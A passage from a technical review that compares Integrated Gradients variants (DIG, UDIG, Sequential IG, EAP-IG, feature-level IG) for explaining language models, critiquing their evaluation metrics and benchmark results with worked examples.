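- Sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything except the top 20%. Lower is better.
- Log-odds is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, after replacing the top 20% with padding. More negative is better.

For example, if the probability is 0.95 for the whole review, 0.50 without the top words and 0.80 with only the top words, comprehensiveness is 0.45 and sufficiency is 0.15. The table gives the log-odds on SST-2.

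| Model | IG | DIG, Greedy | DIG, MaxCount |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.950 | −1.222 | −1.259 |
| RoBERTa | −0.738 | −0.756 | −0.826 |
| BERT | −0.670 | −0.879 | −0.777 |

Sanyal and Ren report that DIG beat IG and three other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations, all except RoBERTa on IMDb. This is roughly right, but it doesn't hold on every measure. RoBERTa gained little on any dataset, and on Rotten Tomatoes its comprehensiveness was 0.148 with Greedy and 0.149 with IG. Human judges also ranked DIG's highlighted words above IG's, in 50 sentences from each of two combinations, but such rankings only measure whether an explanation is plausible.

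It is less clear whether staying close to real words caused the gains. When Sanyal and Ren picked each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary, the log-odds for DistilBERT on IMDb was −0.834, compared with −0.446 for IG and −0.878 for the best version of DIG. Random anchors therefore gave about 90% of the improvement over IG, and about 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. Sanyal and Ren also correlated the log-odds with the distance to the nearest word. The correlation averaged 0.32 but ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, and each value was calculated from only three methods.

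### Evenly spaced points

Choosing anchors by moving from neighbour to neighbour doesn't guarantee evenly spaced points, so one step may cover a large part of the distance to the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) try to prevent this in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*. Their method, UDIG, marks equally spaced points on IG's straight line, then looks for words near each of them. It picks one word for each point by the Greedy or MaxCount rule and adjusts that word's coordinates as DIG does.

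The path can therefore bend towards words while staying close to the line. But there may be no word nearby. In the earlier example of perpendicular embeddings, the midpoint of the line is closer to its two ends than to any other word.

UDIG has the same properties as DIG, including completeness for the exact integral and dependence on the axes. Its sums had a median completeness error of 15 to 31% across the tests, compared with 30 to 110% for DIG's. Both are far above the 5% that Sanyal and Ren accept, so a user still could not treat the scores as a full account of the output.

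Sinha Roy and Kundu report that UDIG beats IG and DIG on almost every measure for film reviews. However, they changed both the path and the baseline, replacing padding with the mask token, and their IG results for SST-2 are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline. Enguehard had tested ordinary IG with the mask token on the same datasets. The table compares the comprehensiveness scores.

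| Data and model | IG in Sinha Roy and Kundu | UDIG, mask | IG, mask, in Enguehard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.389 | 0.445 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.345 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | 0.209 | 0.365 | 0.534 |
| IMDb, BERT | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.302 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.273 | 0.341 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.307 |

The straight line with a mask baseline scored higher than UDIG in all six cases. The exact differences mean little because the two studies used different samples of IMDb reviews, but the pattern suggests that the new baseline explains UDIG's advantage.

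UDIG also improved slightly on IG in a question-answering task, where the model marks the start and end of the answer in a passage. Deleting the top-ranked half of the tokens lowered the probability of the start position by 0.742 with UDIG and by 0.732 with IG. With 30 points, UDIG takes six times as long as IG.

### One word at a time

DIG and UDIG both move all the words at once. Enguehard objects that even if every point lies near a real word, the words together may form a sentence with a different meaning or none. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore gives each word its own path. To score "good" in "the movie was good", it starts from "the movie was [MASK]" and moves the last embedding in a straight line from the mask to "good", while the other words stay fixed. It then does the same for each of the other words.

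Let x be the text and x̄ⁱ the same text with word i masked. For coordinate j of word i, whose value in the mask's embedding is x̄ᵢⱼ, the attribution is

SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

The word's score is the sum over j. Enguehard then divides all the scores by the norm of the whole list, which doesn't change their order.

Only word i moves on this path, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus its attributions add up to the whole change in the output:

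Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

Enguehard states this equation as a form of completeness that holds for each word. But the right-hand side is the output for the text minus the output with one word masked, which one can compute without a gradient by running the model twice. This is an old method called occlusion.

Masking one word at a time takes 26 runs of the model for a 25-word sentence, whereas Sequential IG with 50 steps takes 25 × 50 = 1,250 gradient calculations. Enguehard's calculations for BERT on 2,000 IMDb reviews took about five days on one graphics processor. Masking also works for a classifier behind a web interface or one built from decision trees, so the token score of Sequential IG is model-agnostic, even though its own procedure needs gradients.

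The gradients add a breakdown of each word's score by embedding dimension. This could help someone who studies the embedding space, but the breakdown depends on the arbitrary choice of axes, and Enguehard sums the values across dimensions before using them. The gradients also add an integration error, which subtracting two outputs avoids. With 10 steps instead of 50, comprehensiveness for BERT on SST-2 fell from 0.392 to 0.373.

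### Properties of the one-word scores

The token scores depend only on the model's outputs for the text and its masked versions, so the meaningless points in between don't affect them. The sentiment models x₁x₂, x₁²x₂ and x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ all get the same scores, so Sequential IG is implementation invariant in the strict sense, while IG is not.

With this approach, completeness no longer holds for the text as a whole. In the earlier two-token example, where F = a₁b₁ + a₂, a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), the output is 5. If the mask is a zero vector, removing the first token lowers the output to 0 and removing the second lowers it to 2. The scores are therefore 5 and 3, which add up to 8 because both include the product a₁b₁ = 3. IG divided this product between the tokens and gave scores of 3.5 and 1.5.

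The scores can also be too small. Suppose a review contains "great" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for a positive rating of 1. Masking only one of them leaves the rating at 1, so both words get a score of 0. For a smooth model of this kind, F = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), IG gives each word ½.

Enguehard says that the method also fails to preserve symmetry, and gives the example of a model with F(x₁, x₂) = F(x₂, x₁) and two identical words. But the two words get equal scores in this example, because masking either one gives the same output. Symmetry can fail between single coordinates of different words, but this hardly matters if one reads only the word scores.

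### Results for Sequential IG

Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's experiments with the padding token and the mask token as baselines. The table gives simple averages over the nine combinations of model and data.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, padding | Comprehensiveness, mask | Sufficiency, padding | Sufficiency, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| DIG | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
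| Sequential IG | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Using the mask instead of padding as the baseline doubled IG's comprehensiveness but raised DIG's only a little. IG with the mask had higher comprehensiveness than DIG with either baseline in all nine combinations of model and dataset, so the straight line was not the main cause of IG's poor results with padding. Sequential IG was slightly better than IG with the mask on average, though IG had higher comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on IMDb and DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes.

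The table leaves out log-odds because those results aren't comparable across baselines. The log-odds test apparently replaces words with whichever token serves as the baseline. Gradient × input has no baseline, so it should rank the words the same way in both sets of experiments. On Rotten Tomatoes its comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the same in both, but its log-odds for BERT is −0.806 in the padding experiments and −0.438 in the mask experiments.

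Enguehard concludes that the key to good explanations is keeping the interpolated sentences close in meaning to the original. This is hard to accept because the equation for the token score shows that the interpolated sentences don't affect it. The experiments in effect compare IG with a deletion method, but they don't include single-word deletion itself.

### What deletion tests reward

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and log-odds all delete or replace words, so methods that do something similar have an advantage. In a text of five words, the top 20% is a single word. If F is the probability of the label, the word with the highest Sequential IG score is by definition the one whose replacement lowers that probability most, so no other method can beat Sequential IG on log-odds on such a text.

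Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove a similar result for two other tests. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted label. The other compares the ranking of the words with the effect of removing each one separately. Single-word deletion is the best possible method on both, because its scores are the effects the tests measure.

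The advantage shrinks when the test removes many words. Zhou and Shah calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a RoBERTa model on SST, averaging over every number of removed words, from none to all. They also searched directly for the word ranking with the largest difference between the two measures, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
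|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Single-word deletion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Single-word deletion did about as well as IG. Deletion misses words that can stand in for each other, and this shows up in a test that removes several words. LIME and SHAP, which run the model on texts with many words missing, did better than both.

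Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts these measures would use a method that doesn't optimize them. They recommend their search because they found no strong evidence that it merely exploits quirks of the model, and it was competitive on tests where the important words were known. But a high score may mainly reflect how closely a method matches the test. IG computes how the output builds up from the baseline, which need not predict what happens when words are removed.

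The results also depend on what replaces the deleted words. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared erased words, unknown tokens and masks with replacements written by a language model. The rankings of attribution methods stayed consistent when different language models wrote the replacements, but differed significantly with the other kinds of replacement. Instruction-tuned models, the kind behind most chatbots, tended to treat crudely altered texts as unlike their training data, while models trained for one classification task were less sensitive to the alterations.

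Masking is least problematic in models that see masked text throughout their training, such as the diffusion model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. For models without a mask token, Enguehard recommends the padding token, despite having objected that its embedding is untrained. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either the padding token or the zero vector.

### Independent comparisons

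Later studies by other researchers do not confirm a general advantage for Sequential IG. Aghababaei and colleagues compared it with IG on their RoBERTa model for agency, using a zero baseline for both. Sequential IG did better only on comprehensiveness for texts of up to 10 tokens. The top 20% of such a short text is only one or two tokens, so a deletion method should have an advantage there. On their shortest texts, Sequential IG took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 seconds for IG. They left out DIG because of the computation it requires and because Sanyal and Ren's own results showed no consistent improvement on RoBERTa.

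*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. In Known, the model completes a fact with one word. In LongRA, it has to find a related word despite an irrelevant sentence in between. In WikiBio, it continues a Wikipedia biography by 10 tokens. The tests randomly blank out parts of each token's vector instead of deleting whole words, and the amount depends on the token's score. The table gives averages over the six models on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no better than random scores.

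| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential IG | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Single-word deletion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Sequential IG was worse than IG for every model on the first two tasks and better for five of the six on the third. It was also worse on average than single-word deletion on all three tasks, although the two methods should give the same scores if they replace a word with the same thing. The difference must come from the replacement, the integration error or the way of combining the dimensions, and any of these would be a reason to use single-word deletion, which is simpler.

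The LongRA averages may be unreliable. Eight of the nine older methods each have the same score, to four decimals, on both Gemma models, which looks like a copying error. Sequential IG is still behind IG without those models. Noiser's lead is also hard to interpret, because it scores a token by adding noise to its embedding, which is close to what the tests do.

Another problem with tests that blank out part of each vector is that the amount they remove depends on the scores, so they can remove more of the input for one method than for another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) revises the tests to control how much of the input remains. It compares IG with eight other methods, including random scores, on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but it does not test DIG, UDIG or Sequential IG. There seems to be no published test of DIG or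 UDIG on models of this kind.

### Newer paths, mostly for images

Few of the researchers who designed new paths for image models have tried them on text, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. Their method subtracts the baseline from the input and uses singular value decomposition to break the result into patterns ordered by size. The path adds these patterns from largest to smallest. In a photograph, the large patterns tend to be the main shapes and the small ones fine texture and noise. A parameter ω controls how much the steps that add the patterns overlap, and ω = 1 gives the straight line.

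They measured how quickly the score rose as they added pixels in order of attribution, then subtracted how well it held up as they removed pixels in the same order. On ImageNet photographs with one standard network, the difference was 0.342 for their path at ω = 0.4 and 0.159 for IG. They then applied the method to 500 film reviews, treating each review's embeddings as a matrix with one row per token.

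| Text model | IG | Spectral, ω = 0.4 | Spectral, ω = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.272 | 0.223 | 0.271 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 0.268 | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| BERT-base, IMDb | 0.228 | 0.155 | 0.223 |
| BERT-large, IMDb | 0.162 | 0.171 | 0.164 |

The new path did worse than IG in three of the four cases and about as well only when it was nearly straight. Kim and colleagues conclude that the largest patterns in a matrix of embeddings do not generally carry the main meaning, and they present the method as one for images.

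Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, propose a path for continuous inputs. They measure a path's length by how much the output changes along it and look for the shortest path, called a geodesic, which avoids steep gradients where it can. They tested the method on artificial two-dimensional points and on photographs, but not on text. The method keeps completeness, but the path has no tendency to stay near real words, since the gradient may be small where no word lies.

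They also claim that, for geodesics, the absolute values of the attributions add up to the absolute change in the output, so positive and negative attributions never cancel. This can't hold in general. For example, let F = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ stands for "charming" and x₂ for "boring", and suppose both words appear in the input. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. The partial derivatives are 1 and −1 everywhere, so every path, including the geodesic, gives attributions of 1 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 2, while the output changes by 0. A reader would also want the explanation to show both words.

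For images, some methods keep the path near realistic inputs by training a generative model and moving through its internal space. Niwarthana and colleagues note that the quality of the generative model then limits the quality of the attributions. For genetic data, they repeat Enguehard's objection to DIG, since moving each variant to a valid value still produces combinations that no person in the data has. Their path therefore goes only through the genotypes of real participants. This works because every participant has a value for the same list of variants. Film reviews don't share a list of positions in this way, and moving from one real review to another would change many words at each step.

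## Large language models: generated text and internal activations

At each step, a language model generating text computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary and then picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random. The pick changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, as with a classifier's argmax. People who apply IG to generated text therefore explain a score for a token after the model has picked it.

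### Which score to explain

The usual choice is the log-probability. If the model gives each token v a raw score s_v, called a logit, then the log-probability of token a is

log p(a) = s_a − log Σ_v exp(s_v)

The log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, which makes them convenient for longer texts. Using them instead of probabilities also changes which part of the path contributes most to the attributions. Suppose the probability of a token rises from 0.00001 to 0.01 in the first half of the path and from 0.01 to 0.9 in the second. Almost all of the increase in probability happens in the second half, but the log-probability rises by 6.9 in the first half and 4.5 in the second. With log-probabilities, most of the total attribution therefore comes from the first half, where the token goes from almost impossible to unlikely.

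One can also explain the difference between two candidates. The sum over the vocabulary then cancels:

log p(a) − log p(b) = s_a − s_b

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses log p("are") − log p("is") to study how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Attributions for this difference help explain why the model favors "are" over "is", which is a narrower question than why it wrote "are". Several words in "The keys on the cabinet" make a verb likely to come next, whether singular or plural. Suppose "cabinet" has an attribution of 2.0 for "are" and 1.8 for "is". Because IG is linear, its attribution for the difference is 0.2, and the part that only makes a verb more likely cancels.

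Some prompts have many correct continuations. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give a model the text "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which any number from 42 to 99 could sensibly complete. They score the output by the total probability of those numbers minus the total probability of 00 to 41. Summing logits would not work because logits have no common scale. A single-token score also fails when the answer has several tokens. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, leave Gemma and Qwen out of their arithmetic task because these models write every digit as a separate token.

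### Explaining a whole answer

Explaining each token of a 1,000-token answer separately, with 50 IG steps per token, takes 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 forward and backward passes. At half a second each, that is about seven hours.

The tokens can share forward passes, because most language models predict each token from earlier tokens only. One run over the whole text gives the log-probabilities of all 1,000 tokens at a given point on the path. This reduces the forward passes to 50, but the method still needs 50,000 backward passes, because each token's log-probability has its own gradient.

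To explain the answer as a whole, the software can add up the 1,000 log-probabilities and differentiate the sum, which takes only one backward pass per step. By linearity, the result equals the sum of the 1,000 separate attributions, with a thousandth as many backward passes. But a sentence in the prompt that made one part of the answer more likely and another part less likely may get a score near zero. Explaining the answer sentence by sentence is a compromise that takes 2,000 backward passes for 40 sentences.

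Attributions also depend on how the path treats the answer's own tokens, which the model reads as input when it writes the next one. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "Paris. Paris lies on the Seine." If the answer's tokens stay fixed while the question moves from baseline to actual text, the second "Paris" is likely at every point of the path because the first is already there. Integrated Gradients then attributes little of the second "Paris" to the question, although the model would not have written about Paris without the question.

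*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that builds a graph of how much each generated piece of text depends on the prompt and on every earlier piece. The influences on each piece add up to 1, and CAGE multiplies them along the graph's paths to trace each piece's dependence back to the prompt.

For example, suppose the first piece of an answer depends 80% on sentence A of the prompt and 20% on sentence B. The second piece depends 10% on each sentence and 80% on the first piece. A and B have equal direct influence on the second piece. When we add their indirect influence through the first piece, A gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 and B gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26.

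Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% across several models, datasets and underlying attribution methods. The graph's shares are never negative and sum to 1, so unlike IG's attributions, they can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely, and they don't add up to the change in log-probability. The graph also requires separate attributions for each generated piece, so it doesn't reduce the number of backward passes.

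In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) look for the passages in a long context that led to an output. They report that existing methods such as Shapley values perform poorly on this task, take too much computation, or both, and they speed these methods up with an informed search over the passages. This kind of search helps methods that rerun the model with parts of the input missing, because they need more runs when there are more parts. It helps IG less, because one backward pass covers every token of the prompt, so the number of passes doesn't depend on how the user groups the input. Each pass still takes longer and needs more memory as the prompt grows. The user can save time only by using fewer steps or explaining fewer outputs.

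It is unclear whether the scores justify even the calculation that needs less compute. In the *Noiser* tests, IG did no better overall than deleting single words. The more thorough tests on open-weight models apply IG inside the network, which is a different use.

### IG at an intermediate layer

A model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, are continuous, so one can interpolate between them without needing a point between two tokens. The baseline activations usually come from running the same model on an altered prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet". This is easier to justify than padding or zeros, because the altered prompt is ordinary text and differs from the original only in the property under study. The choice of baseline still determines what the attributions explain. Comparing these two prompts can show where the model handles grammatical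 number, but not where it recognizes that a verb must follow, because both prompts need a verb.

Let h be the activations of a layer on the original prompt, h′ its activations on the altered prompt, and G the rest of the network, which turns these activations into the score. IG then attributes the change in the score to the layer's entries instead of the tokens:

IGⱼ = (hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G(h′ + α(h − h′))/∂hⱼ dα

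If everything the model uses later passes through this layer, the attributions add up to the difference between the scores for the two prompts.

There is another way to define IG for a layer, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, state for any path in the input space. Here the input moves in a straight line, and the earlier layers turn this line into a curve h(α) through the layer's activations. IG follows the curve:

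IGⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G(h(α))/∂hⱼ × dhⱼ/dα dα

For a straight input path this is *conductance*, which, as Lundstrom and colleagues describe it, accumulates the gradient that flows through each neuron.

The two definitions generally disagree. Suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, a layer computes h₁ = x² and h₂ = x, and the output is h₁h₂. Along the straight line (α, α) in the layer's activation space, h₁ and h₂ each get an attribution of ½. Along the curve (α², α), h₁ gets 2/3 and h₂ gets 1/3. Both pairs add up to 1, the increase in the output.

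The example also shows a weakness of each definition. The straight line passes through (½, ½), which this layer can never produce because h₁ is always the square of h₂. The curve contains only states that the layer can produce, but in a language model those states come from blended embeddings that don't correspond to any text.

### Finding circuits with EAP-IG

Researchers use these attributions mainly to find *circuits*, small parts of a network that are enough to perform a given task. A circuit consists of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them. Researchers can test a connection directly by activation patching. They run the model on the original prompt, replace the connection's value with its value from the altered prompt, and measure the change in the score. Each connection needs its own run, and even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters,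 has 32,491 connections by Hanna and colleagues' count.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a connection from component u to component v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂zᵥ

EAP takes the gradient only at the original prompt, so it has the same saturation problem that led to IG. Circuits found with plain gradients can miss important components as a result. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses circuits to decide where to edit a model's factual knowledge, cites saturation as its reason for not relying on plain gradients.

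EAP-IG, a method from Hanna and colleagues, replaces the single gradient with an average over m points. Although it is used inside the network, it interpolates between the token embeddings of the two prompts. It runs the model at each point and averages the gradients at v.

EAP-IG differs slightly from IG because it multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, while conductance multiplies the change and the gradient at each point of the path. In the example above, the average gradients along the curve are ½ for h₁ and 1/3 for h₂, and both entries change by 1. The scores are therefore ½ and 1/3, which add up to 5/6 instead of 1. This loss of completeness matters little because EAP-IG only has to rank the connections, and adding scores across successive layers would count the same effect several times anyway.

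Averaging also makes it possible to use the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the target. It measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those for the original prompt. This target doesn't work with plain gradients because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the original prompt. Its gradient there is therefore also zero, and EAP gives every connection a score of zero. At the blended points, the gradient is generally not zero.

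Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on six tasks with GPT-2 small. They kept the circuit's connections as they were, replaced everything else with activations from the altered prompt, and measured how much of the model's score remained. On this scale of faithfulness, 1 is the full model and 0 is the model on the altered prompt. The gains over plain gradients varied by task:

- Completing a name: EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6 when the target was a difference of logits, while real patching exceeded 0.8.
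- Gender bias in pronouns: both methods trailed real patching for circuits of up to 500 connections but exceeded 0.8.
- Later years: EAP-IG led EAP by about 0.1 for small circuits.
- Countries of capital cities: EAP-IG led by at least 0.2 at every size.
- Verb agreement: EAP's circuits had a faithfulness of zero until they reached 1,000 connections. They lacked the essential link from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward block.
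- Categories of objects: with 2,000 connections, EAP-IG with the divergence as its target was fully faithful, and EAP was about halfway there.

EAP-IG tended to match real patching more closely than EAP did on the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit. Its errors in predicting the effect of patching were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and it was worse at ranking all the connections, so its better circuits did not come from more accurate estimates overall.

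### Few steps, or none in between

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps for IG, but Hanna and colleagues use five, and their tests suggest that three would be enough. They suggest this could be because ranking connections doesn't require an accurate integral, and because the activations for two similar prompts are probably much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

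A variant of EAP-IG without blended inputs averages the gradients at the original and altered prompts. EAP-IG beat this variant on only one of the six tasks, verb agreement.

For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x going from 0 to 2, the slopes at the two ends are 1 and 0. Multiplying their average by the distance gives ½ × 2 = 1, the correct attribution, whereas using only the gradient at x = 2 gives 0. The exact match is partly luck, because if x goes from 0 to 10, the same rule gives 5 when the correct attribution is still 1. But a second gradient can show that an input matters when the first is taken where the function is flat.

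The variant computes both gradients on real prompts, so the model never processes a blend of two tokens. A user who distrusts such blends can therefore avoid them with little loss when finding circuits. Attributions that add up to the change in the score still require the whole path.

### Interpolating features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Marks and colleagues look for circuits made of more specific parts. They use *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

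x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i in this text, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part the autoencoder does not reproduce. Ideally, each feature has a meaning people can recognize, such as "plural subject".

Marks and colleagues interpolate the strengths fᵢ and the error ε themselves, at ten points between the two runs. Their printed formula sums the ten gradients without dividing by ten. They found plain gradients accurate for most features of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. But plain gradients underestimated effects in the first feed-forward block and at early points in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. IG improved those estimates considerably. The scores for connections between features still use plain gradients.

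If only one feature moves along the path, its attribution equals the effect of patching that feature, which can be measured with two runs of the model, as with Sequential IG for single words. Integrated Gradients saves computation by moving all the features of a layer component together. This gives thousands of attributions at once, but they measure something slightly different from the effect of patching each feature alone. For example, if the score is f₁f₂ and both features go from 0 to 1, each gets an attribution of ½, although patching either one alone would lower the score by 1.

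Circuits with fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on verb agreement, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues caution that this comparison is unfair because each error term contains a whole vector of numbers.

In a more persuasive, practical test, a classifier learned to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, using data in which every nurse was a woman and every professor a man. On balanced data, its output matched the person's profession in 61.9% of cases and gender in 87.4%. A person then inspected the features with the highest IG scores and removed those that concerned gender. Afterward, the output matched profession in 88.5% of cases and gender in 54.0%, where 50% is chance. The test had no second prompt to serve as the baseline, so each feature's baseline was zero. Zero has a clearer meaning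 for a feature than for a token's embedding because it means the feature is absent.

### Plain gradients and IG in MIB

Mueller and colleagues compared plain gradients with two versions of IG, both with five steps. One blends token embeddings, as Hanna and colleagues do. The other blends internal activations, as Marks and colleagues do, and has to run separately for each layer. For the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B, it needs about 160 passes instead of 5.

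They built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and measured the faithfulness of each. The table gives the circuit-model distance, which is the average gap between 1 and the circuits' faithfulness across all sizes. Lower is better, and random circuits score about 0.7.

| Task and model | Plain gradients | IG, embeddings | IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
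| Completing a name, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Completing a name, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Completing a name, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
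| Easy science questions, Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard science questions, Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that IG with blended embeddings performs best on average, but its lead on this measure is small. It averages 0.09, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 for the other two columns, and without the one large gain on Qwen, plain gradients would be slightly ahead of both versions of IG. On a second, private set of test questions, plain gradients average 0.09 and IG with embeddings averages 0.07, and plain gradients are still better for Llama on multiple choice and hard science questions.

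The measure may also understate IG's advantage. It weights all circuit sizes between 0 and 100% equally, so circuits with less than 2% of the connections make up only 2% of the result. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits of 1 to 2%, the range where plain gradients failed on verb agreement.

IG looks much better on a second measure, which is based on how well a circuit performs the task rather than how closely it matches the model. IG with embeddings beat plain gradients in all eleven cases, averaging 1.56 against 0.93. IG with activations averaged 1.30 and beat plain gradients in seven. A value above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The highest value, 3.20 for Gemma on completing names, shows that IG is good at finding the parts of the model that help with the task, but not that the circuit works as the full model does, because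 the model also contains parts that hurt performance.

Only one model in the benchmark, a six-layer network trained to contain a particular circuit, has a known correct answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the connections, IG with activations scored 0.81, plain gradients 0.73 and IG with embeddings 0.71. This reverses the order of the two IG versions, but the result comes from a single small network. The four language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for much larger current models.

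### Whether internal paths avoid the problem

Interpolating activations avoids half-tokens, but it creates mixed internal states that the model may also never produce. Mueller and colleagues defend patching with activations from a second prompt because each component then takes only values it would really have. IG loses this advantage at every point between the two endpoints.

Mixtures of two prompts' activations are probably less strange than mixtures of a text and a padding baseline. If two activation vectors have length r and the cosine of the angle between them is c, their midpoint has length r√((1 + c)/2) and lies r√((1 − c)/2) from either end. For perpendicular vectors, c is 0 and both values are 0.71r. If two similar prompts produce activations with a cosine of 0.9, the midpoint has length 0.97r and lies 0.22r from either end.

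The same reasoning supports EAP-IG, even though it blends tokens. When "key" changes to "keys", only one embedding moves, between two closely related words in an otherwise ordinary sentence. EAP-IG also doesn't have to divide credit between several changing tokens, although the scores inside the network still depend on the blended embeddings.

In MIB, IG with activations and IG with embeddings performed similarly on most tasks, and activations did much worse on science questions with Llama. If blended tokens were a serious source of error in these tasks, activations should have done clearly better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blended tokens, though, because the activation version also creates mixtures in every layer. Still, choosing a similar second prompt seems to matter more than choosing the space in which to interpolate.

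The output can still jump when Integrated Gradients is applied to internal activations. In a mixture-of-experts model, changing one layer's activations along the path can make a later router switch experts.

### Jumps in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can add further jumps. Marks and colleagues use an older type based on ReLU, in which a feature's strength grows continuously from zero. Many newer ones use JumpReLU, which returns z if z exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a feature with a threshold of 1 jumps from 0 to 1 when it switches on. Others use TopK, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. When one feature displaces another from the top k, it appears at full strength and the other drops to zero, as happens with experts in top-k routing.

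Whether this affects IG depends on whether the path starts before or after the encoder. Marks and colleagues interpolate the feature strengths after the encoder computes them. A feature that is 0 in one run and 2 in the other passes through every value in between, and the decoder only adds up multiples of fixed directions, so no jump occurs. However, the path includes strengths between 0 and the threshold, which a JumpReLU encoder never outputs.

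The jumps return if the path starts earlier, such as at the token embeddings, and the encoder runs again at every step. For example, if a single activation x goes from 0 to 2 and a feature has threshold 1, the feature's strength is 0 up to x = 1 and equals x after that. If the software replaces the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the output jumps by 1 at the threshold. IG along the curve then attributes 1 to the feature instead of 2, so the result fails the completeness check.

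Most circuit methods add the error ε back to keep the model's output the same, but the check then no longer helps. In the example, the error equals x up to the threshold and drops to 0 as the feature switches on. The two jumps cancel, so the model's output rises smoothly from 0 to 2. IG misses both jumps. It gives the feature 1 for its rise from 1 to 2 and the error 1 for its rise from 0 to 1. The total is correct, but half of it goes to the error, which is 0 at both ends of the path.

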